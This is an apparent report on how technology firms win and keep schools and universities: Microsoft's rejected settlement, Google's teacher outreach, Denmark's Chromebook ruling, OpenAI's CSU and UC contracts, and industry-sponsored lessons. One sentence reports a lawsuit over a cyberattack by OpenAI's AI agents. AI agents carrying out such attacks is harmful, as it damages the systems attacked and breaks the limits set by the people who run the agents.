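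Apple's history fits another mechanism in their survey. A company that must charge old and new customers the same price can set it high to profit from the old ones or low to attract new ones. The more customers it already has, the more it gains from a high price, but a high price lets newer companies win first-time buyers by charging less. Large market shares therefore tend to shrink. Apple had long charged more than its rivals, and schools were buying many computers for classrooms that had never had any, so cheaper competitors could grow without persuading teachers to give up their Apples.

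### Microsoft's billion-dollar offer

In November 2001, Microsoft proposed to settle more than 100 private lawsuits by giving software, computers and training to poor schools. The plaintiffs accused it of using its dominance to overcharge millions of customers. Tracing them all would have been impractical, and American courts sometimes let a company fund a good cause instead of paying each customer.

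The offer covered public schools where at least 70% of pupils qualified for free or cheaper school meals. Trotter (2002), in *Microsoft's Technology-Giveaway Plan Rejected*, put the number of eligible schools at about 14,000. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Settlement Agreement* (2001), Microsoft would pay $150 million into a new foundation for buying technology, and up to $100 million more to match donations from others. It would also spend $160 million on technical support and $90 million on training, and ensure that schools could get at least 200,000 refurbished computers a year for five years. Schools could also request free Microsoft software, including Windows and Office, in most cases with one free upgrade during the five years.

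Microsoft valued the whole package at more than $1 billion. Most of that was software, priced at what schools normally paid, but an extra copy costs its maker almost nothing. In the break-even formula, if a free copy cost Microsoft $1 instead of $20, a switching cost of less than $4 would justify the gift. AI companies don't have quite the same advantage, because every answer they give a free user takes computing power.

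Schools could formally choose any brand of computer. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the benefits would work for both Windows machines and Apple's Macintoshes, and the foundation had to follow the schools' choices when it made grants. But the foundation could pay only a third of the price of a new computer, so a school buying a new $900 Macintosh would still have to pay $600. A school could get a refurbished computer for $50 or less. Refurbished machines could include Macintoshes, but Apple argued that few of them would be.

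Other software companies feared that free Microsoft products would ruin their sales to schools. Glenn Kleiman of the Education Development Center, a research organisation, sent the judge a letter signed by 56 specialists in educational technology, many of whom did not believe the plan was neutral between brands. Jobs said Apple was "baffled" that a settlement meant to penalise Microsoft for breaking the law would help it expand into one of the few markets it did not control.

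Judge J. Frederick Motz rejected the plan on January 11, 2002. He wrote that it seemed to be a way of "flooding a part of the kindergarten through high school market", where Apple had traditionally been stronger, with Microsoft software and refurbished computers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he agreed with critics that people could see the free software as "court-approved predatory pricing".

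Motz also had two objections unrelated to competition, either of which might have been enough for him to reject the settlement. He found that the foundation had too little money to achieve its charitable purpose, and he could not tell whether the settlement was fair to the customers. Fox News reported that Microsoft thought it might owe as little as $200 million, while some of the plaintiffs' economists put its liability at $18.9 billion or more.

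Motz did not object in principle to a settlement that benefited schools. Trotter reported that Motz was willing to consider a revised plan, and Pinsent Masons reported that he suggested more money for new computers or for software from other companies. Microsoft (2002) replied that it had already changed the proposal so that schools could use "the software and platform of their choice".

His concern about predatory pricing seems to conflict with Farrell and Klemperer's view of low introductory prices because their simplest model assumes that companies start out equal and that competition between them passes the later profits back to the customer. Microsoft, however, already dominated most of the software market, and few of its rivals could have afforded a gift of this size. Farrell and Klemperer also warn that incompatible products often favour the company with the most existing customers.

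Later settlements in individual states gave schools more choice. Borja (2006) reported in *Antitrust Suits Yield Windfall in Tech Funds* that schools in 12 states and the District of Columbia stood to receive up to $865.6 million, which they could spend on products from many companies. Minnesota's schools could choose from more than 1,500 products. Minneapolis spent $3 million of its $6.1 million on equipment and the rest on teaching software. California's schools had received more than $450 million by December 2016, according to CapRadio (2016). However, Microsoft had agreed to provide part of their share as its own software (Microsoft, 2003).

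The original plan never took effect, so we can't tell from it whether a large gift would have locked schools in. Apple's share of the school market had also fallen to 23% before Microsoft offered the schools anything. The vouchers are more useful as a model for AI companies. If OpenAI's main aim is to give poorer schools access to AI, it could fund credits that a school may spend with any supplier. A company that insists on giving only its own product presumably has another aim too.

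### Google and the teachers who trained their colleagues

Google entered schools with free software and later with cheap laptops. Its email, documents and storage, now called Google Workspace, run in a web browser, as does Google Classroom, which teachers use to set and collect work. The laptops, called Chromebooks, are built around a web browser. According to the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, 25 million students were using Chromebooks at school and 30 million teachers and students were using Google Classroom by about 2018.

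Teachers did much of Google's promotion. Esther Wojcicki, a journalism teacher in Palo Alto, designed its Google Teacher Academy, which held a pilot at the company's headquarters in November 2006. Google expected each teacher it certified to lead at least three training sessions for other educators nearby. If 50 certified teachers each led three sessions for 20 colleagues, they would reach up to 3,000 people.

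Schools paid for much of the training that followed. The Tech Transparency Project describes an industry of consultants who taught teachers to use Google's products and were paid from schools' staff development budgets. In the break-even formula, this lowers c because schools pay for part of the company's offer, and it raises s because a school that leaves has to retrain its staff.

The early training materials did not always require a district's approval. Wojcicki advised teachers to have pupils open Gmail accounts, and to create "dummy email accounts" if the district blocked email. Apple had lost ground when decisions moved from teachers to central offices. Google started with the teachers, so by the time a central office considered whether to adopt Google's tools, some of its schools might already have depended on them.

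The Tech Transparency Project credits much of Google's growth to this outreach, but price must have mattered too. A district with a fixed budget can give laptops to more pupils if each laptop costs less. Nobody randomly assigned teacher advocates to districts, so their influence is hard to separate from that of price. The internal slides about lifetime loyalty don't help separate them, because they date from 2020, when Google was already well established in schools.

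Google also made it easier to leave other suppliers. A teacher could use Google Docs on the Windows computer her school already owned and move her lessons over a few at a time. When that computer wore out, a Chromebook would run everything she had come to use. A switching cost that would deter a school if it came all at once may be manageable over five years. Chatbots also run in a browser, so their makers can win schools from competitors just as gradually.

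### Denmark's attempt to change the terms

A data-protection dispute in Denmark nearly forced schools to stop using Google's products. In 2019, Jesper Graugaard discovered that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube. According to The Local (2024), a friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message. Graugaard complained to the Danish Data Protection Agency, which began investigating how municipalities handled pupils' data.

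The Danish data protection agency acted first against Helsingør. In 2022 it banned the municipality from processing personal data with Google Workspace until the municipality had properly assessed the risks and complied with European privacy law. The agency expected many of its conclusions to apply to other municipalities with similar arrangements, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*. *Understanding the Danish Chromebook-case* (Kjølbye, 2022) reports that the agency upheld the ban on August 18, 2022. The agency later suspended the ban while municipalities redid their assessments.

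In January 2024, the agency issued an order to 53 of Denmark's 98 municipalities. Schools could let Google use pupils' data to provide the educational service, keep the service secure and meet legal duties, but they had no legal basis for letting Google use the data to improve its products. The municipalities had to explain by March 1 how they would comply, and to comply by August 1. They could stop sending Google the data or get the company to stop using it for the forbidden purposes. According to The Privacy Dad's *Final Decision on Chromebook Case in Denmark*, Parliament could also pass a law allowing the transfers.

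The order did not ban Chromebooks, but Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google* suggested that schools might in practice have to block them if Google would not change how it processed the data. Some schools considered moving to Microsoft 365. The agency warned them that a "corresponding issue" arose there because Microsoft would also receive pupils' data, according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024).

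The dispute shows how slowly schools leave a supplier, even under legal pressure. More than four years after Graugaard's complaint, over half of Denmark's municipalities were still working out how to make their use of Google lawful. A price increase would probably give a school less reason to react than a ban would, although the school would have more time to do so.

It is weaker evidence of lock-in, though, because many of these schools may have been happy with Google. The agency was also willing to let them stay if the data use changed. And if Microsoft's terms raised the same problem, a school could have spent a lot on moving and still not complied with the law.

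Switching costs can weaken a customer's position in negotiations even if it never tries to leave. Helsingør alone could not credibly threaten Google with losing much business, and Google would have known how disruptive a move would be for the municipality's schools. An order to 53 municipalities gave the company a much stronger reason to offer different terms. American districts could do something similar by negotiating AI contracts together, as some already do with standard privacy agreements.

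### Two changes in forty years

American schools have changed their main supplier twice since the early 1980s, from Apple to Windows computers and then to Google, though most schools use products from several companies. These changes are good evidence that winning schools once doesn't guarantee that a company will keep them, and they support Farrell and Klemperer's statement that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

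Each change took years. A child who started school in 1984 could have finished in 1997 having used mostly Apples, and she would have benefited little from her school's eventual freedom to buy other computers. A company can also make a good profit in that time, although the formula limits how much of that profit can come from switching costs alone.

Both changes happened when schools were buying a different kind of computer and cheaper alternatives were available. Teachers' training and software had favored Apple, but they didn't help it much once schools wanted networked office machines. It is therefore risky to predict the future of AI in schools from today's chatbots. A school might stay with a slightly worse chatbot for years, then leave quickly when a competitor sells something that does a different job.

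AI should be easier to replace than a room full of Apple computers, because a school can switch chatbots without waiting for hardware to wear out. But companies are adding features that will make leaving harder. A teacher who has Claude review her students' exit tickets every afternoon would have to rebuild that routine elsewhere, and a district that connects an AI agent to its registers and gradebook would have more to replace. Google has an advantage in schools that already use Workspace, since it can put Gemini inside the documents and email teachers use every day.

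Districts in the free teacher programmes have until the summer of 2028 to find out how much work it would take to leave. One school could use a competitor's product for a term and record the hours its staff spend moving files, rewriting materials and learning the new tool. A district that finds switching takes two hours per teacher can bargain over the price with some confidence, while one that finds it takes 40 would do better to know that before it has to start paying.

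## Large university contracts with AI companies

Schoolteachers in the free programmes won't have to pay before 2028, but some universities already pay for AI. California State University (CSU), a public system of 22 campuses, signed its first contract with OpenAI in January 2025 and renewed it in May 2026. The University of California (UC), a separate system of ten campuses, announced a much cheaper agreement in November 2026. Students at both get ChatGPT Edu for free, and the universities pay far less than most customers.

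### CSU's first contract

In December 2024, a California State University (CSU) planning document called a partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp[ortunity]", according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). A month later, CSU signed an 18-month, $17 million contract with OpenAI without asking other companies to bid. A later document advised officials to explain the lack of bidding by saying that the deal was essential to CSU's AI strategy and that OpenAI was "uniquely positioned" to meet its needs. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told NPR that OpenAI was the most cost-effective way to reach more than half a million people.

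Clark may be right about the cost, but without bids it is hard to know what Google or Microsoft would have charged. EdSource describes the contract as OpenAI's largest with any higher education institution. Competitors might have made some very low offers to win a customer with that much publicity value.

Public records described in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* show that CSU paid roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026. The price at full scale was $30 per user a year, or $2.50 a month. Spreading the $17 million total evenly over 18 months and 500,000 seats gives a lower figure, about $23 a year, because the first six months covered only 40,000 users. The University of Pennsylvania offered ChatGPT Edu to its departments at $13 per user a month, according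 to *Wrong Way Round*, an essay by the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs.

CSU's discount was partly due to its version of ChatGPT Edu having lower usage limits. Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* stated that users could send 10 messages every five hours to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's better models at the time, before they had to switch to a weaker one. The contract included a price for raising these limits to those of other ChatGPT Edu customers.

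*CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reported that only about 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts, or roughly 250,000 of the system's 533,000 people. CSU therefore paid about $60 for each activated account in its first full year. Activation also overstates use. When CSU surveyed its students in autumn 2025, only about a quarter of those who used ChatGPT said they used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one. Some probably had old conversations saved in personal accounts and saw no reason to switch.

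### The renewal

CSU now pays $13 million a year for three years, or about $19 per seat annually, and can cancel in any year with notice. The number of seats rose from 500,000 to 675,000, and students can keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate. CSU will pay $52 a year per active user if the same 250,000 people use their accounts, or $41 if 47% of the 675,000 seats are active.

CSU's yearly bill of $13 million is higher than the first contract's average of $11.3 million a year, but that average includes six months when only 40,000 people had access. Compared with the last full year, the bill fell by 13% and the price per seat by 36%.

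California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* lists data privacy first among the reasons for staying with OpenAI, and continuity second. Students and staff were already using ChatGPT in courses, research and daily work, and CSU wanted to spare them having to "essentially start from scratch with a new service". CSU was citing the difficulty of switching as a reason to stay less than two years after its first purchase.

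CSU also compared prices. OpenAI's price works out to $1.60 per user a month, while the closest competitor asked $8. For 675,000 users, the competitor's offer would have cost $64.8 million a year.

That comparison doesn't so far fit Farrell and Klemperer's pattern of bargains followed by ripoffs. OpenAI charged CSU a fifth of the rival's $8 price. If $8 was the best rival offer for an equivalent product, OpenAI could have added most of CSU's switching cost to that price and still kept the contract.

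However, CSU does not name the competitor or say whether its product had the same limits. A competitor that expected to lose may also not have made its best offer. Profit can grow even as the price falls if the cost of running the models falls faster, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

### UC pays two dollars a head

UC began more gradually. Its first agreement set terms under which individual campuses could buy licences (University of California, *OpenAI*, 2024). It ran for three years from June 2024, with options for two further years. Echelman's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the minimum price as $10 per user a month for ChatGPT Edu.

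On November 19, 2026, the University of California (UC) announced that it would buy access to ChatGPT and Codex for its students, faculty and staff. The agreement costs $1.2 million and runs from December 1, 2026 to December 1, 2027. Faisal (2026) reported in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* that it covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff. That is about $2 per person. The agreement excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, so it may cover fewer staff, but even if it covered only students, the price would be about $4 per person. After the announcement, a UC spokesperson told Echelman that the purchasing amendment was not final, so some terms could still change.

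UC went ahead over the objections of its faculty leaders. The Academic Council, the executive body of the faculty senate, heard about the plan on October 21 and asked UC's president on October 30 to delay it. Its chair, Susannah Scott, objected to inadequate consultation but wrote that the council was not against AI. The senate learned of the final decision one hour before the public did, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The announcement came three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents.

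| Agreement | Yearly cost | People covered | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, January–June 2025 | $3.8 million (half of it paid, for six months) | 40,000 | $95 |
| CSU, July 2025–June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| CSU, from July 2026 | $13 million | 675,000 | $19 |
| University of Colorado, from 2026 | $2 million | 100,000 | $20 |
| UC, from December 2026 | $1.2 million | 565,000 | $2 |

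The Colorado figures come from Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) and assume the university fills every seat it is allowed to.

UC's $2 is lower than CSU's $19, but according to Faisal it covers only the basic models, and anyone who wants the advanced ones must buy credits, at a 20% discount. UC Davis had already seen a similar change. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced that the price of a staff licence had fallen from $240 to $144 a year. The same agreement introduced daily limits of three images and five "deep research" queries, in which the chatbot searches for and analyses many sources. Use beyond these limits, the advanced models and Codex all draw on an allowance of 100 credits a week.

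Suppose that 5% of the 565,000 people at UC come to need $10 worth of credits a month. The credits would cost $3.4 million a year, almost three times the basic fee. The total bill can therefore rise even if the price of a seat doesn't, which makes the fall in seat prices a poor guide to what universities will spend. The extra spending wouldn't necessarily be a sign of lock-in, because people might buy the credits simply to use a better model.

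### Why OpenAI might sell so cheaply

CSU has about 140,000 more OpenAI seats than it has students and employees, and roughly half of those people had not activated their accounts by the last count. Extra seats make a contract look generous, but an account that nobody opens costs OpenAI almost nothing to supply.

Eidenmueller's explanation is that when a famous university adopts a chatbot, its reputation makes it easier for others to follow. He estimates that ChatGPT Edu is worth $4–8 million a year to its users at Oxford, and that Oxford's example could bring OpenAI tens of millions in profit from other customers. He therefore thinks AI companies should pay universities.

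Eidenmueller's essay presents these numbers as estimates, and the second is little more than a guess because it assumes that Oxford's choice could win OpenAI dozens of contracts. CSU's planning document also described the publicity as a benefit to CSU, though paying for it makes little sense if OpenAI gained more from it. But his argument fits UC's price better than Pennsylvania's, because at $2 a person OpenAI is already close to giving the basic service away.

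Graduates are another possible source of income for OpenAI. A CSU student can use ChatGPT Edu throughout her degree and her first year of work, then loses it at about the time she can afford to pay. If 5,000 graduates subscribed to ChatGPT Plus for a year because they had used the university version, they would pay OpenAI $1.2 million, as much as UC pays for its entire system. But OpenAI loses the subscriptions of students who would have paid for Plus while at university, and it has to run the service for everyone who uses it.

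If this is the plan, CSU could keep getting cheaper renewals while its former students pay the full rate, so no one could detect the plan from renewal prices alone.

### The case for equal access

CSU's administrators argue that access to AI was uneven before 2025 because some campuses provided tools and others did not. UC makes the same argument about individual students. Zach Justus, who runs faculty development at CSU's Chico campus, told NPR that without a university version "you're just systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Sejal Daterao, a master's student at Long Beach, said she would struggle to afford a premium subscription.

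Universities have good reason to buy some form of chatbot access for their students. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, while CSU pays $19 for a seat. Students also use chatbots whether or not the university provides one. Defending the University of Colorado's contract in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*, Stevens (2026) wrote that more than 28,000 people at the Boulder campus had already registered ChatGPT accounts with their university email addresses. Under the contract, OpenAI does not train its models on their conversations, so students who would never have paid for a subscription also get better data protection.

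The contracts do less to equalise access to the best models. Under the message limits that CSU accepted in 2025, students who could afford their own subscriptions still had an advantage. UC's credits may also favour students who can afford to pay, unless departments cover the cost. Most CSU students who used ChatGPT stayed with the free version, so the contract changed little for them.

Equal access is a reason to buy AI tools, but it doesn't justify choosing OpenAI without competing bids. CSU responds that no other company came close on price. Its critics reply that it should have spent the money on teaching when it faced a $144 million budget cut. Cancelling the contract would have covered about 9% of the cut.

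### What CSU would lose by leaving

Some of the work staff have put into ChatGPT would be hard to move to another supplier. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions* explains that campuses can build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and material, for particular courses or offices. CSU is also running 63 faculty-led projects that use AI to redesign teaching in subjects from Japanese to computer science. It plans "deeper institutional integration" in its next phase, and connecting more of its daily operations to ChatGPT would leave it with more to rebuild if it changed suppliers.

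Training may be easier to transfer. In *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), professors criticized the workshops for mostly covering general uses of AI and giving little advice on using it in class. Such general training is about as useful with Claude or Gemini as with ChatGPT, so it does little to tie CSU to OpenAI.

If 5,000 employees each needed ten hours to rebuild their material with a new supplier, and an hour of their time cost $60, the move would cost $3 million, less than a quarter of one year's fee. Moving to the $8 competitor would cost another $52 million every year. For now, OpenAI's discount gives CSU a much stronger reason to stay than switching costs do.

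CSU would be exposed to a market-wide price rise even if it could easily leave OpenAI. If OpenAI raised its price to $8 in 2029 and every competitor charged the same, CSU would have to find an extra $52 million a year or take the chatbot away from people whose courses had come to assume they had it. CSU would be dependent on the chatbot if it had given up other ways of doing the work by then, though not locked in to OpenAI, because no competitor would be offering a better deal.

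### Other suppliers and models on campus

UC uses several suppliers. Its agreement with OpenAI is not exclusive, UCLA gives students Google's Gemini, and UC Davis offers Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and its own chatbot. CSU also describes its strategy as "multi-vendor", although its deal with OpenAI is the only major financial arrangement it has disclosed in its AI initiative, according to Mills Rodrigo. California's community colleges work with four technology companies on AI, including Google and Microsoft, but their chancellor's office has not made a systemwide financial deal with an AI company.

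A university can make changing supplier easier still by putting its own website between users and models, as UC San Diego does with TritonGPT. According to the university's *TritonGPT Large Language Models (LLMs)*, users can choose among several models, and the default is Meta's Llama, which runs at the university's supercomputer centre. UC San Diego adds and retires models as it evaluates them. When a model changes, users may notice different answers, but they keep the same login and website. Yale and Dartmouth have similar platforms. Dartmouth's offers OpenAI's models, Claude and Copilot alongside models the university hosts itself.

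Llama is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. No supplier can withdraw a copy that a university already has, or raise the price of using it. In *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, Swift (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are three to six months behind the leading commercial ones. He concludes that a university shouldn't sign a long exclusive contract for an advantage that will soon be available for free.

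For most coursework, a delay of a few months hardly matters. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) treats an open model as an acceptable replacement if its benchmark scores are within 20% of those of the top commercial models. Such a model might not be good enough for a research group that needs the best one available for a difficult proof.

Swift also considers the objection that the advantage has moved from the models to the software that lets them work as agents. He replies that this software is even easier to replace. That may be true for a programmer who switches between coding tools, but it is less convincing for a university that has built hundreds of custom assistants on one company's system and connected them to its own records.

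Craig Hayward, an adviser to the community colleges, told Echelman that universities' own systems are cheaper and more private but "not quite necessarily as intuitive". Users of these systems have to write better prompts to get good results. A campus that keeps an open-weight model as a reserve might therefore find that few people choose it while ChatGPT is free to them.

### How a low price can weaken the alternatives

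UC San Diego forecast that running TritonGPT on its own hardware would cost about 40% less over three years than similar cloud services, according to Ithaka S+R's *How Can Universities Create AI Tools for their Communities?*. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, which they promise will cost a "fraction" of what commercial products do.

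Such forecasts depend heavily on the commercial price. The community colleges have about two million students and faculty. ChatGPT Edu for all of them would cost $240 million a year at the minimum price in UC's 2024 contract, so building something for $21 million would be a bargain. At UC's new price, ChatGPT Edu would cost about $4 million, and a legislator could reasonably ask why the colleges want to build anything.

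A university with its own AI platform can refuse a price increase, but one that abandoned its platform because ChatGPT cost $2 would have to rebuild it first. OpenAI's discounts can therefore make universities less able to refuse higher prices, whether or not OpenAI intends this. This is the strongest reason to expect prices to rise eventually, although Google and Microsoft can also afford to sell to universities cheaply, and both would have to stop doing so.

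### Terms that make it easier to leave

CalMatters, the news organisation that Echelman reports for, has published CSU's first contract and UC's 2024 contract online. Under the services agreement that OpenAI (2025) signed with CSU, licences added during the term are charged at the customer's current price unless the order form sets another. OpenAI therefore can't raise the price of extra licences mid-term once a campus has become reliant. The clause doesn't protect CSU from a price rise at renewal, and it makes CSU responsible for understanding which settings allow additional purchases.

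The yearly right to cancel in CSU's second contract is more valuable. CSU knows its price for three years but can leave if a better offer appears. The University of Colorado has a three-year contract that it renews annually, and Stevens cites the annual renewal in response to worries about lock-in. Neither provision reduces the work of switching, so they help most if the university has tested a replacement before the deadline for giving notice.

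UC Davis also keeps people from renewing ChatGPT Edu through inattention. Its licences, unlike Google's student plan, do not renew automatically, and staff who want another year must ask for it. From these requests, the university can learn each year how many people want ChatGPT enough to fill in a form, which CSU can't learn from the number of activated accounts.

Of the two systems' agreements, UC's expires first, in December 2027. If OpenAI then asks for much more than $2 a person while its competitors' prices have not risen, UC will find out whether switching to one of them is practical.

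## Sponsored teaching materials and what students come to believe

A university that buys ChatGPT for half a million people also has to teach them about it, and AI companies offer free courses for this. Other industries have supplied lessons about their own products for decades. In the early 1990s, American pupils could learn about waste from a packaging association, breakfast from Kellogg's and energy from Exxon. Lessons like these might change what pupils believe about a product even if they never buy it.

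### Misleading without a false sentence

Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, examined 77 sponsored teaching kits for *Captive Kids* (1995) and found significant factual errors in only a few. Many of the others were misleading in ways a fact-checker could easily miss.

A sponsor can do this through its choice of topic. Six of the kits dealt with solid waste, and their sponsors made disposable products or packaging, used a lot of packaging, or provided recycling services. According to Consumer Reports, five of the six presented recycling as the main solution and avoided serious discussion of buying less or reusing things.

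Leaving out one fact can also change the meaning of another. The Aseptic Packaging Council taught that drink boxes are easy to recycle, but didn't mention that few communities had programmes to recycle them. Talk About Alcohol, a British programme from a charity partly funded by the drinks industry, has an online diagram of what alcohol does to the body. Van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distilling the curriculum* that the diagram shows only a male body, which makes it easy to leave out breast cancer. The programme's manual for teachers does mention breast cancer, so what pupils learn may depend on which part their teacher uses.

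Procter & Gamble's kit *Decision: Earth* taught that disposable diapers are better for the environment than cloth ones. The company was the largest American maker of disposable diapers, and it didn't tell pupils that it had paid for the study behind this claim. A coalition of environmentalists asked the attorneys general of 11 states to investigate, and Procter & Gamble stopped distributing the kit in early 1994. The cloth-diaper industry, which also had a commercial interest in the issue, had brought the coalition together.

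Some lessons present the user as responsible for the harm a product does. The drinks company Diageo has sponsored the Smashed Project, a theatre programme about underage drinking, since 2005. One of its lessons, "What influences us?", asks pupils to rank influences such as the weather, the news, an argument, friends and Facebook. The suggested influences don't include alcohol advertising or prices. The lesson is right that friends affect whether teenagers drink, but it directs pupils' attention to their own ability to resist.

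A lesson can also make a product seem inevitable. The Exxon Energy Cube, a kit from the oil company's education foundation, implied that alternatives to fossil fuels were costly and out of reach. Solar power was expensive in 1995, but a pupil who learns only that alternatives are out of reach has little reason to ask what might make them cheaper.

### How Consumers Union rated the kits

Consumers Union started collecting materials in late 1993 and gathered more than 200 examples. It rated the 111 that came with a teaching guide, because they explicitly claimed to be part of the curriculum. These were 77 kits, packets and posters, 29 contests, and five schemes that rewarded children for reading.

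The raters asked whether the information was accurate, whether it covered the topic fairly and completely, and how much it promoted the sponsor. They used two sets of published guidelines, one from a business group, the Society of Consumer Affairs Professionals in Business. Consumer Reports notes that the group's standard requires that materials "do not deceive or mislead by omission". The raters also consulted Consumers Union's experts on ecology and nutrition, which an ordinary teacher could not have done.

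They judged nearly 80% of the 77 kits to be biased or incomplete, and more than half to be commercial or highly commercial. Independent developers had produced about half of the kits, and some kits had the endorsement of an educational association, but neither independent development nor endorsement reliably indicated a more objective kit.

Some sponsors produced good material even on subjects where they had a stake. DuPont, a chemical company, paid for a kit on waste that stressed using less and repairing things. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club accepted the American Forest Foundation's forest programme as sound, although Consumers Union found a slight bias towards managed forestry.

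The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Consumers Union didn't rate ordinary textbooks by the same criteria. If half of textbook chapters on waste also left out something important, sponsorship would explain only about 30 of the 80 percentage points. Consumers Union also excluded materials from campaign groups without obvious corporate backing, though it acknowledged that these often promote a viewpoint too.

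To judge whether a kit favoured its sponsor, the raters had to know who had paid for it, and their employer had been calling for schools to become "ad-free zones" since 1990. They had not drawn a random sample either. The individual examples are therefore more convincing than the percentage. Anyone can check whether a lesson on reading cereal labels skips the line for sugar, as one from Kellogg's did.

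### Lessons about alcohol and oil

Van Schalkwyk and colleagues studied fewer programmes in more detail. They chose the Smashed Project, Talk About Alcohol and a third British programme, Drinkaware for Education, all from organisations that had received money from the alcohol industry. Between 2017 and 2019 they collected lesson plans, slides, worksheets and manuals from teachers and websites. Two researchers read everything independently, agreed on a list of themes and then reread all the material.

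All three programmes explained underage drinking mainly by peer pressure and poor choices. The researchers found only one reference to advertising in the materials, a suggestion that children might assess an alcohol advert at home with their parents. The phrase "responsible drinking" appears 28 times in Talk About Alcohol's 116-page manual and is vague enough to include both moderate drinking and not drinking at all.

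Talk About Alcohol is meant to delay drinking, but some of its exercises are surprising. A version of musical chairs for younger children includes a prompt about being able to name five brands of alcohol. A worksheet for 14- to 16-year-olds asks them to weigh alcoholism and fights against benefits such as jobs, "lively city centres" and work for bottle manufacturers. The charity behind the programme estimates that more than 700,000 children have used its games, films or lesson plans.

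Van Schalkwyk and colleagues acknowledge that the materials contain facts and that children should learn about peer pressure. They chose the Smashed Project and Drinkaware partly because other researchers had already criticised them, so their results don't show how common these problems are in industry-funded lessons generally. They also did not examine lessons written by a public health agency, and those lessons may spend a lot of time on peer pressure too.

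Their method leaves room for disagreement about individual passages. In one Drinkaware lesson, a student pretends to pour wine into a large glass at a party, and the class then measures how far the drink exceeds a standard one. The researchers count this among the lessons that seem to teach drinking skills. Another reader might think it useful for a 15-year-old to learn how much a large glass holds before she goes to her first party.

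Oil, gas and coal companies have also written lessons about their products. In *Captive Kids*, Consumers Union judged four energy kits one-sided: one that praised coal, two that praised natural gas, and the Exxon Energy Cube. The American Coal Foundation taught that the earth might benefit from more carbon dioxide. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues describe an American programme sponsored by BP and Shell that told children "a little warming might be a good thing".

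More recent criticism concerns lessons that present climate change as real but focus on what individuals can do about it. Eaton and Day, whose research on fossil-fuel teaching van Schalkwyk and colleagues quote, concluded that this focus shields the industry from criticism and is an attempt to discourage young people from questioning corporate power. Pupils who spend a lesson on switching off lights have less time to discuss who decides which power stations to build. Researchers would have to ask pupils to find out whether the lesson actually discourages such questions.

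A company may also gain from teaching a subject without any obvious slant. *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries* describes how the oil and gas company Woodside Energy trains volunteers to help teach Earth science in Western Australia. The geology lessons may be excellent and still leave pupils with a better opinion of Woodside, an effect that a study checking only for biased content would miss.

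These studies examined what lessons contain but did not measure how they affect students. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, and Consumers Union did not test students either. A biased worksheet may have no effect on a teenager who is bored by it.

### Tobacco companies' advertisements against smoking

Tobacco companies have promoted programmes to prevent youth smoking since the 1980s. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, internal industry documents show that the companies wanted to head off regulation, keep access to young people and restore their credibility. Some campaigns ran on television, so researchers could estimate how much of the advertising teenagers had seen.

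*Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) combined television ratings from 75 American media markets with surveys of 103,172 school pupils from 1999 to 2002. It controlled for tobacco policies, other anti-smoking advertisements, and differences between pupils and places. Pupils' exposure to tobacco companies' anti-smoking advertisements for teenagers had little relation to whether they smoked or what they thought of smoking.

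The companies also advertised to parents, and these advertisements may have done harm. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise*, pupils in grades 10 and 12 (roughly 15 to 18 years old) who were more exposed to them thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more and intended more strongly to smoke. Wakefield and colleagues also found that greater exposure was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. If 25% of pupils would otherwise have smoked, this would raise the figure to about 27%.

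Because the advertisements weren't randomly assigned to places, they could look harmful without having any effect if tobacco companies bought more airtime where teenage smoking was already a problem. The researchers' controls reduce this risk but can't remove it. Their method also couldn't show how long any change in a pupil's attitudes lasted.

A later study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), followed the same young people over time to compare the tobacco industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements with truth, a national anti-smoking campaign. Young people who remembered truth agreed more with anti-smoking beliefs and were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" had stronger intentions to smoke soon, but remembering the advertisements had no significant overall link with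 their beliefs about tobacco or with whether they started smoking.

Comparing teenagers by whether they remember an advertisement is weaker evidence than randomly assigning them to see it, because those already curious about cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them. One of the four researchers also worked for the foundation that ran the truth campaign. Still, neither study provides much evidence that tobacco companies' prevention advertising works.

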